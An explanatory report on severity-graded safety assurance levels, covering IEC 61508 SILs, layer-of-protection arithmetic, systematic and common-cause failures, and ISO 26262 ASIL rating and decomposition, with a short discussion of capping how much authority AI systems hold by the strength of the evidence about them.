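# Severity-graded assurance levels in functional safety and how much authority AI systems may hold

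## What does a safety assurance level decide?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, or failing safely when it cannot. Examples include emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, railway signalling and the interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. Engineers grade the evidence they require for such a system by how bad its failure would be, and each industry has its own grades. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable protection systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Carmakers use four levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, under ISO 26262. Aviation has five design assurance levels, from E up to A, which govern work on aircraft software under DO-178C, and nuclear regulators have their own classes. "Assurance level" is a general name for all of these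 grades.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for functional safety. Its basic guide, IEC (2004), uses an electric motor to show what the term covers. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

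### Hazard, severity, exposure and tolerable risk

A gas water heater illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. A thermostat turns the burner on and off to keep the water at a set temperature. If the thermostat sticks, the water keeps heating, so heaters commonly also have a cut-out that shuts off the gas above some limit, and a relief valve that vents the tank if pressure builds anyway. On 19 January 1982, a hot-water tank exploded through the cafeteria of Star Elementary School in Spencer, Oklahoma, killing a teacher and six students and injuring 34 others, as Shalaway (1982) reported in *The Shock Lingers After Oklahoma Explosion As Officials Seek*. According to a later trade-press account, Buildings' *Hot-Water Heaters*, a technician had replaced the gas valve and relit the heater. Cafeteria workers then noticed that the water was again much too hot, and nobody answered their next call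 before the tank exploded at lunchtime. The state's chief boiler inspector found problems with the burner controls and a relief valve that showed signs of tampering.

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a tank of overheated water under pressure. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with the probability of the harm, which depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same tank is the same hazard behind a cafeteria wall at noon as in a farm outbuilding that someone visits twice a year, but exposure is higher at the cafeteria and one explosion there could kill more people.

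Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. They advise drafters to avoid "safety" as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because the public tends to take the word as a promise of no danger at all. The tolerable level cannot be calculated. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs depending on whether an airline or an air force flies it.

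That judgement can be made badly. Oklahoma's inspection law in 1982 covered high-pressure steam boilers but not water heaters, and according to *Buildings* other places had the same gap. In effect, the legislature had graded equipment by consequence and put the school's heater in a class that needed no outside inspection.

### Random, systematic and common-cause failure

Protection devices can fail through random hardware faults, which come from wear and tear, or through systematic faults, which come from errors in specification or design and make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs (Brazendale, 1995). If the contacts in the heater's cut-out corrode after eleven years, that is a random fault. Nobody can predict which unit will fail next, but a manufacturer with enough units in service can count the failures and calculate a rate.

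Suppose instead that the designer placed the temperature sensor beside the cold-water inlet. Every unit then has the same defect and will fail to trip when its tank overheats. Fitting a second identical cut-out gives no extra protection. A failure rate isn't useful either, because the device fails every time the relevant conditions arise and works the rest of the time. Most software faults are of this kind. Code does not wear out; it fails when an input triggers a mistake that was already there.

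According to IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and SILs exist because systematic failures became increasingly important in complex systems. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traced 34 control-system incidents to the phase of work in which the primary cause arose. Faulty specification accounted for 44% of them, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. About two thirds of the failures were therefore already in the system before it entered service. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprinted it unchanged and held that the findings still applied. Even with these limits, the distribution suggests that better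 components would not have prevented most of the incidents.

The third term, common-cause failure, refers to one cause defeating several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-out and the relief valve each fail on one overheating in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together on one overheating in 10,000. Now add a single cause that disables both on one overheating in 1,000, perhaps a contractor who services both and sets both wrongly. The combined figure becomes roughly one in 900, and improving either device hardly changes it. At Star Elementary, two safeguards were defective on the same day. The inspector's initial findings do not establish whether one cause, such as poor maintenance, lay behind both.

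*Control systems*, the regulator HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, lists reliable hardware, redundancy, fault detection and regular proof tests as defences against random failures. Against systematic and common-cause failures, it lists a properly managed process from specification through to modification, separation from shared power supplies and shared management, and diversity, meaning safeguards that work on different principles. Under the test in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, a protective layer counts as independent only if someone can demonstrate that no potential common cause links it to any other layer in the claim.

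### A level belongs to a function in its setting

A SIL is a property of a safety function, a specific job that must be done to prevent a specific accident. People in industry often speak of "a SIL 3 valve" or "SIL 2 software", which is misleading.

The IEC guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts for cleaning. Engineers first analyse the hazard to decide what the safety function must do: once the cover rises 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. They then assess the risk to decide how certain they need to be that the function will work. The required level is higher if a failure could take off the operator's hand than if it would leave a bruise, and higher if operators lift the cover many times a day than if they lift it less than once a month. The function in the example needs SIL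 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands if the function operates only rarely.

That grade covers the interlock switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake together, in that machine. If the same switch is used on a machine with a slower blade, the required level may be lower. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, a support page from the industrial controls maker Omron, correctly explains that a component labelled SILn can support functions up to that level, but does not by itself bring a function to that level. HSE likewise warns that the level of the whole function must still be confirmed, even when a supplier quotes a SIL for a subsystem.

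If a system performs several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent of each other, the requirements for the highest level among them apply to the entire system. This is expensive for a system with many functions, because the most dangerous one sets the level for all the others.

A safety assurance level sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, and engineers can calculate whether a design meets it. The level also determines how rigorously they must work to prevent systematic failures, including how formally they write the specification, which programming methods they may choose, how they test, and who checks the result. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Concepts and Requirements* that a reliability target alone is not enough for a system that depends heavily on software, because the usual failure measures mainly cover hardware. An engineer can claim a level only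 if the hardware, the software and the wider process all satisfy it, so excellent components cannot compensate for a careless specification.

IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety function works when needed, but nobody computes that probability for software. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* uses "SILn software" to mean software that its developers wrote with techniques suited to level n. The label therefore describes how the developers worked, and they expect a low failure probability to follow. That expectation may well be reasonable, but it is a different kind of support from a measured failure rate, and the certificate uses the same number for both.

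Lundteigen and Rausand also distinguish three uses of the term SIL. The required SIL comes from the risk analysis. The claimed SIL is the level that analysis and tests support before installation, and the achieved SIL is the level that operating experience and failure reports support afterwards. If a function has a required SIL of 3 but a claimed SIL of 1, someone has to fix the shortfall, usually by improving the system or adding another safeguard.

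### Capability, assurance and authority

Assurance is separate from capability and authority, though an assurance level is easy to mistake for a rating of how good a system is or a licence to act. Capability is what a system can do. Assurance is how strong the evidence is that, in a stated setting, the system will do what it should and will not do something dangerous. Authority is what it may decide or do without another's approval, including how large and how reversible its actions are.

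Suppose the school replaces its thermostat with a controller that learns the kitchen's habits and heats water ahead of the lunch rush. The controller is far more capable than the cut-out, which can only close a gas valve, but the cut-out may have much better assurance because its one behaviour is simple enough to test exhaustively. A sensible owner could let the controller choose any temperature within fixed limits and give the cut-out final control over the gas, so that the less capable device holds the more important authority.

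Engineers already give automatic devices more authority over some actions than others. An automatic trip can shut a plant down by itself when a measurement passes its limit, but HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. This difference makes sense if a needless stop only loses some production, while restarting with the fault unrepaired could kill people.

Driving has an explicit scale of authority, the automation levels 0 to 5 defined by the engineering society SAE. As the National Academies describe them, a Level 2 car steers and brakes but its driver must stay engaged, a Level 3 driver may disengage but must be ready to take over on request, and a Level 4 car needs no human within predefined conditions, which might be dry freeways in daylight. The level shows who has to watch the road, but it doesn't measure how often the software errs or show how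 that rate was established. A system low on such a scale can still concern safety engineers. The IEC counts a decision-support tool as safety-related if its wrong answers affect safety, even though a person takes the action.

### Running the link backwards

The standards start with the consequences of failure and work from there to the evidence required. In the IEC's overview, engineers specify the risk, determine the integrity the safety function needs, and then build the system to meet it. The job the system must do determines what evidence they must produce.

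Someone deciding how much authority to give an AI system often has the opposite problem, because the system already exists and the evidence about it may be hard to improve. The natural approach is to use the same link in reverse, by finding the level that the available evidence would satisfy and allowing the system only those actions whose worst failure calls for no more than that level. In the terms above, the claimed or achieved level comes first and caps the required one. The rest of this report examines whether this approach works for learned systems, from neural networks in cars and aircraft to general-purpose agents that carry out open-ended tasks with software tools.

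Reversing the reading does not give one maximum consequence for a given body of evidence, because exposure counts as well as severity. The same evidence might justify a serious action once a year but not a thousand times a day. The two readings also reduce risk by different means. A protection function normally makes an accident rarer without making it less severe, whereas a limit on authority can rule out the worst accident. Such a limit resembles what ISO/IEC call inherently safe design, which they rank ahead of guards and warnings because even well-designed guards can fail. The limit works only if someone can say in advance what the worst outcome of a permitted action would be.

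The question is pressing for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules an engineer wrote, because both kinds of evidence are weak for them. There is often no full specification for the rigorous process to start from. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems need failure rates below one in a billion. The first rate is per image and the second per hour, so the comparison is only indicative. Yet a main reason for using learned components is that they can cope with open environments nobody has fully mapped, so the pressure to give them authority is greatest where the evidence is hardest to get.

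## How does IEC 61508 turn a hazard into a required failure rate?

Engineers who apply IEC 61508 estimate how often an accident would happen without a new safety function, decide how often they could tolerate it, and divide the tolerable rate by the estimated one. If the function acts only when something has gone wrong, the result is the largest share of those occasions on which it may fail, which determines the SIL. Systematic failures have no usable rate, so the standard covers them with a second set of requirements.

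### Why the standard has two halves

Before the 1980s, industrial shutdown systems used simple electromechanical relays for their logic. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how many safety engineers objected when programmable controllers began to replace the relays. The engineers knew how to read and check a relay circuit, but a software fault could stay hidden for a long time. Software was also easier to alter, each update could introduce a new fault, and the profession had no agreed way of developing it safely. However, programmable devices could report their own faults and handle shutdown logic far too large for relays.

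Early installations gave the objectors some support. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, lists poor workmanship, documents that did not match the plant as built, weak operating and maintenance procedures, and justified concern about staff competence, none of which involves parts wearing out. HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, and a German draft standard followed in 1990. Ron Bell of HSE chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, and the IEC began publishing the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998.

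### From hazard to SIL

The IEC organises the work as a life cycle of 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning, and the first five are analysis. The analysts define the equipment and its boundary, then look for hazards and the events that could lead to harm. For each event they estimate the risk without the proposed function, since counting its benefit would hide the need for it. The gap between that risk and the tolerable risk is the required risk reduction. A relief valve or a blast wall may provide part of it. An electrical, electronic or programmable system must provide the rest, and only that part gets a SIL.

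Nothing in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's general part, prescribes a SIL for a particular function or a single method of choosing one. Both the risk estimate and the tolerable level have to come from people who know the plant and its industry. What the IEC does fix is the meaning of the four levels:

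| Level | Needed once a year or less: dangerous failures per demand | Risk reduction factor | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly rate as years between failures, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
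| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

The standard needs two scales because accidents happen in two ways. With a shutdown trip, an accident happens only if the trip is faulty when the pressure rises, so the accident rate is the number of demands per year multiplied by the chance of failure per demand. Railway signalling works all the time, and a dangerous failure may cause an accident at once, so the relevant measure is dangerous failures per hour. The choice of scale depends on the function, not the device that performs it. An airbag controller runs whenever the car is on, but its function of deploying the airbag is rarely needed.

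The two scales agree at about one demand a year. A function that fails on 1 demand in 100 and faces one demand a year allows one accident a century. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, close to the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on the hourly scale. At very different demand rates, using the wrong scale is badly misleading. A trip that fails on 2 demands in 1,000 is SIL 2 on the demand scale, but at 100 demands a year it will fail about once in five years, which is too often even for SIL 1 on the hourly scale.

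For a single system, the IEC accepts no target below 1 failure in 100,000 demands or 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. It describes these limits as what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, and says simple systems may do better. If the analysis calls for more than SIL 4, the team has to add a different kind of safeguard or change the plant.

### A worked example: overpressure in a vessel

Large process plants most often choose a SIL using layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts take one accident sequence, estimate how often it starts and the probability that each independent safeguard fails, and multiply these numbers.

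Suppose that the pressure control on a vessel fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the pressure climbs. The figure is a conventional one. An article in PTQ's *Q3 2022 Issue* (2022), a refining trade magazine, gives one failure in 10 years as the typical assumption for a single pressure transmitter. The vessel has a relief valve, which the analysts expect to fail 1 time in 100. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the same value for screening in its LOPA handbook. The company will tolerate 2 ruptures in a million years. The calculation then has three steps:

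- With the relief valve alone, the vessel ruptures 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.
- A new automatic trip may fail on 0.000002 ÷ 0.001 = 0.002 of its demands, or 2 in 1,000.
- The risk reduction factor is 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500.

The trip will face a demand about once in ten years, so the demand scale applies, and 2 in 1,000 falls in SIL 2.

The specification needs to state the factor of 500 as well as SIL 2, because the level alone is a looser requirement. A trip that fails on 9 demands in 1,000 is within the SIL 2 band, but it would result in 9 ruptures in a million years, more than four times the company's limit.

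Severity affects this calculation only through the tolerable rate. If a rupture could kill dozens of people and the company accepted only 2 ruptures in 10 million years, the same arithmetic would give SIL 3. If a rupture could injure people but not kill them and the company accepted 2 in 100,000 years, it would give SIL 1.

The credit for the relief valve matters just as much. The AIChE table gives a range from the literature and industry of 1 failure in 10 to 1 in 100,000, because the valve's effectiveness is sensitive to the service it is in. The credit also assumes adequate design, inspection and maintenance. With a valve that fails 1 time in 10, the trip needs SIL 3. With one that fails 1 time in 1,000, it needs SIL 1, and with one that fails 1 time in 100,000, the plant needs no trip at all. A judgement about a mechanical valve can therefore change the SIL required of the electronics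 by two levels. Practitioners also complain of the opposite error, in which analysts choose a cautious figure for every layer, the caution multiplies, and the company pays for a high SIL it may not need.

A common-cause failure can also invalidate the result. If a blocked pipe cuts off both the relief valve and the trip's pressure sensor in 1 of every 10,000 overpressures, that alone causes 10 ruptures in a million years, five times the limit.

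### Risk graphs and matrices

Teams without good frequency data can use a risk graph, a decision tree that determines the SIL from four factors: how bad the consequence would be, how often and for how long people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm once the event begins, and how likely the event is without the safety function. For the vessel, moving a workshop away from it would reduce people's exposure and could lower the SIL, although the vessel would be no less likely to burst.

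A risk graph is quick to use, but the judgement about tolerable risk is built into its branches. Whoever drew them decided which combination of answers leads to which level, and the team at the plant may never see the reasoning. The graph also gives only a level, so the designers get "SIL 2" without the risk reduction factor of 500.

The standard also includes, as an example method, a matrix of six likelihood categories and four consequence categories. A rupture rate of 2 in a million years counts as "remote". If the rupture would kill one person, that rate is tolerable under the matrix where further reduction would cost more than the improvement is worth. If it would kill several, the rate is tolerable only where further reduction is impracticable or its cost grossly disproportionate. HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)* describes a method specifically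 for machines, which the committee responsible for the machinery standard, IEC 62061, accepted for an annex.

### Building and checking the hardware

The trip on the vessel consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and a shut-off valve, which together are allowed 2 failures in 1,000 demands. The faults that count toward this limit are the ones that go unnoticed, such as a valve that has seized open, which nobody discovers until someone tries to close it.

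Suppose such faults arise at a rate of λ a year and technicians test the valve every T years. A fault then lasts T/2 years on average before a test reveals it, so the chance that the valve is stuck at a random moment is about λT/2. With one fault in 50 years and a yearly test, this comes to 0.01, five times the allowance for the whole trip. Testing every ten weeks would lower it to 0.002, but would leave none of the allowance for the sensor and the controller.

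The usual alternative is a second valve in series, so that either one can stop the flow. If the two valves fail independently, the chance that both are stuck is about (λT)²/3, or 0.00013. If 5% of the faults seize both valves at once, perhaps because the same dirt reaches both, that adds 0.0005, almost four times the chance of two independent faults. The total of about 0.0006 is still well within the allowance, but adding a third identical valve would reduce it very little.

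Besides this calculation, IEC 61508 sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. One valve has a fault tolerance of zero, and two valves in series have a fault tolerance of one. According to Lundteigen, the minimum depends on the SIL, the complexity of the devices and their documented performance. One of the two routes to it relies mainly on the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either harmless or caught by the device's own diagnostics. If 50 of every 100 failures simply close the valve and self-tests reveal another 30, the fraction is 80%. A higher SIL or a lower fraction calls for more redundancy. The other route uses simpler rules of thumb. On either route, the minimum applies even if a single device would meet the numerical target, so a supplier's optimistic failure rate does not justify leaving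 out a required second device.

The target also has to be met in operation. An allowance of 0.002 is equivalent to the trip being unavailable for 17.5 hours a year. If technicians switch it off for repairs for longer than that without putting another safeguard in place, the outage alone exceeds the allowance. Lundteigen therefore lists compensating measures during any outage among the basic requirements. Operators must also analyse the faults they find, and replace equipment or test it more often if it performs worse than the designers assumed.

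### The half without a failure rate

The calculation for the vessel has no term for the controller's software. The IEC nevertheless lets engineers claim that a function meets its numerical target if the project has met all the standard's requirements. The vessel's owner may therefore claim that a trip that runs on software will fail no more than 2 times in 1,000 demands. Whether rigorous work achieves the stated rate is disputed.

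Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, lists techniques and measures for each stage of development and rates them at each SIL. The ratings are "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended", and a technique's rating can rise with the SIL. One entry in the 2010 edition rates artificial intelligence "not recommended". Demands on test coverage also grow with the SIL. At lower levels, testers exercise the branches and paths through each part of the program. Some projects at higher levels must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

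Another set of tables covers how thoroughly a team applies a technique, since a review, for example, can be superficial or painstaking. According to a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, these tables suggest the lowest grade of rigour for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and higher grades for higher SILs.

Each device in the function therefore receives a rating from 1 to 4, called its systematic capability, and the lowest rating limits the SIL that the whole function can reach. If the trip's controller is rated 3, its sensor 2 and its shut-off valve 1, the function can reach only SIL 1, even if the hardware calculation gives 1 failure in 1,000. The finished design must pass separate checks on failure probability, fault tolerance and systematic capability.

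IEC 61508 also requires a functional safety assessment, in which people independent of the work judge whether the project has achieved functional safety. The higher the SIL, the more independent the assessors must be. Independence matters because a developer who misread the specification while writing the program will probably misread it the same way while checking the program.

### Sector standards and the 2026 revision

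The IEC intended IEC 61508 partly as a template for industry-specific standards, and engineers apply it directly where no such standard exists. The version for the process industries is IEC 61511, first published in 2003. Equipment makers certify their sensors and controllers under IEC 61508, and plant owners and system integrators use IEC 61511 to build complete safety functions from them. The 2004 American version of IEC 61511 was almost identical but exempted existing systems if the owner documented that the equipment was designed, maintained, tested and operated safely.

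IEC 62061 covers machinery and stops at SIL 3. IEC 62279 covers railway software. IEC 61513 covers nuclear plants, and its third edition (IEC, 2026) has replaced the 2011 edition. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for cars.

IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, published in 2010. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). *Standards Development*, a page from the British industry body The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the publication date. The example methods for choosing a SIL hardly change, and the larger changes concern the evidence. Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures, according to the IEC. Part 3 gains requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, and on the software tools that developers use (IEC, 2026). The general part will also set minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate,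 audit and assess a system.

IEC 61508 requires analysts to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they look for hazards, but the IEC refers readers to other standards for requirements on how to defend against them. One of the experts involved predicted complaints about this in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list post about an earlier draft, and described cybersecurity there as "essentially completely left out".

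The new edition also clarifies how far the standard covers artificial intelligence, which the IEC sorts into three technology classes. The 2025 draft covers class I software directly, and class II software only together with the additional requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no way to cover class III software, although engineers may still assign SILs to the hardware that runs it.

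## How do carmakers set a safety level under ISO 26262?

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as brakes that apply themselves. Analysts rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, then use a table to convert the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

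ISO 26262 uses severity, exposure and controllability, which are three of the four factors in IEC 61508's risk graph. It leaves out the fourth, how likely the dangerous event is, because the analyst assumes that the system has malfunctioned and assesses what would happen next.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Analysts rate hazardous events, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road. The same failure in a lit car park is a different event with its own ratings. The classes have the following meanings, with illustrative examples:

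| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | The car scrapes a bollard while parking |
| S1 | Light or moderate injuries | A slow rear-end bump causes whiplash |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable | A crash in town breaks a driver's thigh |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Two cars collide head-on on a country road |
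| E0 | Incredible | An aircraft lands on the motorway |
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | The car stalls on a level crossing |
| E2 | A few times a year for most drivers | The car is towing a trailer |
| E3 | Once a month or more for an average driver | The road is wet |
| E4 | Almost every drive | The car is going round a bend |
| C0 | Controllable in general | The radio suddenly gets louder |
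| C1 | At least 99% of the people involved can usually avoid harm | The driver's seat shifts on the move |
| C2 | At least 90% can usually avoid harm | The headlights fail at night |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm | The brakes fail at speed |

A crash can fall into S3, the top severity class, even when the worst injuries are unlikely. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), which applied the standard to lane-centring steering for the US road-safety regulator, reproduces one of the standard's methods for rating severity. Under that method, a crash is S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of injuries in grades 5 or 6 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 to 6.

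The standard's table has 36 combinations, and adding the three class numbers gives the same level as the table in every case. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. If analysts rate the headlight failure S3, E3 and C2, the total is 8 and the level is B. A total of 6 or less is "quality management" (QM), which means ISO 26262 adds no requirements beyond the carmaker's ordinary quality process. Half of the combinations are QM, and only S3 with E4 and C3 reaches D.

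Adding the class numbers works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. Up to 1% of people fail to avoid harm in C1 and up to 10% in C2, so moving up one class multiplies the risk by about ten. A hazard with the highest severity can therefore have a low level. If a fatal crash is possible only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, and 90% of them could avoid it, the total is 6 and the function needs no ASIL.

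Describing a driving situation more narrowly can also lower the ASIL. Driving fast on a divided highway is E4, but driving fast on a divided highway at night in snow might be E2, which lowers the ASIL by two levels for the same fault. Becker and colleagues used 48 fairly broad situations, built from speed, road type, the driver's manoeuvre and whether pedestrians were present. The standard requires each hazard to take its highest ASIL from any situation, but this doesn't help if the analysts have defined every situation too narrowly.

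### How a torque limit changes the level

Electric power steering adds a motor's force to the driver's. The steering column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, as Becker, Brewer and colleagues explain in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, so a driver can push against the motor. Suppose a fault makes the motor pull the car towards oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. This could cause a head-on collision, which is S3, and people drive on such roads all the time, which is E4.

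The controllability class depends on how hard the motor can pull. If the carmaker caps the torque so that at least 99% of drivers can overpower it and stay in their lane, the hazard is C1. Adding the severity, exposure and controllability classes gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the steering assistance needs ASIL B. With a higher cap that only 95% of drivers can overpower, the hazard becomes C2 and the level rises to ASIL C. With a cap that only 80% can overpower, the hazard is C3 and the level is ASIL D. The road, the crash and the fault are the same in all three cases, and only the motor's authority over the car changes.

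A company whose lane-keeping software can only meet ASIL B could also work backward and choose a torque cap low enough for that level to suffice. Without a driver to overpower the motor, the level would return to D.

However, the cap must also be reliable. If software enforces it and the motor can pull much harder, a software fault could produce a pull that few drivers can resist, a hazard rated S3, E4 and C3. The limiter therefore needs ASIL D, even though the rest of the assistance needs only ASIL B. Becker and colleagues listed seven ways the function that calculates a steering limit could malfunction, and all seven led to a hazard. A motor too weak to exceed the cap would avoid the problem, but the same motor usually has to turn the wheels of a parked car, which takes much more force than keeping a moving car in its lane.

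The company must also show that drivers can overpower the motor. Becker and colleagues rated too little steering from a lane-centring system as ASIL B when the driver was engaged and ASIL D when the driver was not. They rated too much steering as ASIL D in both cases, so an attentive driver is not always enough to justify a lower level.

Regulators have treated excessive torque as a problem in its own right. Draft wording for the UN steering regulation required carmakers to suppress excessive steering interventions so that the driver could still steer. OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked for measurable thresholds for such interventions in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016).

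Controllability also depends on which system the analysts are assessing. Becker and colleagues point out that unintended sideways movement may get a lower ASIL as a braking hazard than as a steering hazard. Analysts assume that the driver still has working steering when the brakes cause the movement, but they can't assume this when the steering causes it.

### What each level requires

The ASIL D target for random hardware failures is about 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508. For a million cars that each drive an hour a day, that is between three and four failures a year. As in IEC 61508, the target does not cover software faults.

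For software, the standard rates development and test methods at each level, as IEC 61508 does. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces part of the list for software tests. The standard highly recommends tests against the written requirements at every level. It recommends fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors to see how the software responds, at levels A to C and highly recommends it at D. From C up, it also highly recommends back-to-back tests, which compare the finished code with the model it came from and add considerable cost. Demands on test coverage also rise with the level, as in IEC 61508.

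As under IEC 61508, independent people must confirm the work, and higher levels require more independence. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, higher ASILs need a functional safety assessment that includes reviews of documents such as the safety plan and the safety case, and audits of whether the company follows the processes it has described.

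The people who rate a hazard often work for the company that will pay to meet the rating. Khastgir and colleagues say that carmakers are always driven towards lower ASILs to keep development costs down, and they consider this bias one possible source of inconsistent ratings.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ASIL decomposition lets a carmaker meet a strict requirement with two parts developed to lower levels. For example, instead of one ASIL D controller, two separate ASIL B controllers might each check that the steering torque stays under its cap. The reasoning is that a mistake in one design is unlikely to coincide with a mistake in the other.

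Decomposition applies to systematic failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), a paper by people who helped develop the standard, explains that decomposition is not meant to lower the hardware target, so the pair of controllers would still have to meet the target for ASIL D. It also reports that some of the ways companies have applied decomposition do not match the standard's intent.

Decomposition assumes that the two parts are sufficiently independent. If they are not, each inherits the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out, and the carmaker has to develop both controllers to ASIL D, which would be more expensive than building one.

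Two controllers can easily lose their independence by sharing an input. A car needs less steering torque at high speed, so both controllers might use the car's speed to set the torque cap. Becker and colleagues identify electrical interference on the connection from the brake system as one way for a steering controller to receive the wrong speed. If both controllers take the speed from that connection, the same interference could give both a parking speed on the motorway, and both would allow a dangerous amount of torque. Having different teams write the software in different languages would not prevent this.

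The claim that two ASIL B designs are as good as one ASIL D design is a convention about development effort, and it is also not based on a measured failure rate. The convention may be sensible, but it depends almost entirely on the analysis of shared causes of failure.

In automated driving, the shared cause may be a condition such as heavy fog rather than a fault. Fog could keep two separate cameras from seeing the road even when both are working as designed. ISO 21448, which complements ISO 26262, covers such hazards, and the 2019 paper proposes ways to include them when engineers check for independence.

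### Different teams give the same hazard different levels

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently experts rate hazards. They recruited 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessment, eight of whom were functional safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. The participants worked in three groups of four, and each group rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked unexpectedly.

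In the first round, the three groups each gave the pedestrian event a different level (A, B and C), and did the same for the braking event (QM, A and B). The researchers then mixed the groups and repeated the exercise. Two groups now gave the pedestrian event ASIL C and would have applied most of the standard's strictest methods to it, while the third gave it QM and would have applied none of them.

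The researchers then gave everyone rules for rating severity and controllability from quantities such as speed, distance and time to collision. All three groups still disagreed about both events. After the groups were mixed again, all three gave the braking event ASIL A, but their ratings for the pedestrian event still differed by up to two levels. The agreement on ASIL A was partly a coincidence, because one group had rated the severity S2 and the others S1, but differences on the other scales cancelled this out. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings for the pedestrian event varied more than those for severity or controllability.

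This was a small study, and some of its features probably exaggerated the disagreement. The groups had 25 minutes a round and less information than a real project team would have. The pod also had no driver, and the standard gives little guidance on controllability in that case. It is also unclear whether the rules caused the later agreement, because by then the participants had discussed the same two events several times. Still, experienced people differed by more than one class, and a difference of one class on any scale is enough to move a hazard up or down a level.

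Most of the replies propose more structure. Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016) say that companies struggle with the standard's ambiguities, and they offer a step-by-step method in *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*. In *SAHARA*, Kemmann (2015) replaces creativity techniques with a model of the system and its situations, so that the results depend less on the experts' experience. Khastgir and colleagues planned to revise their rules, add some for exposure, and repeat the workshops until the ratings converged. They also considered having a second team check the first team's assumptions, but thought carmakers lacked the time and staff for it.

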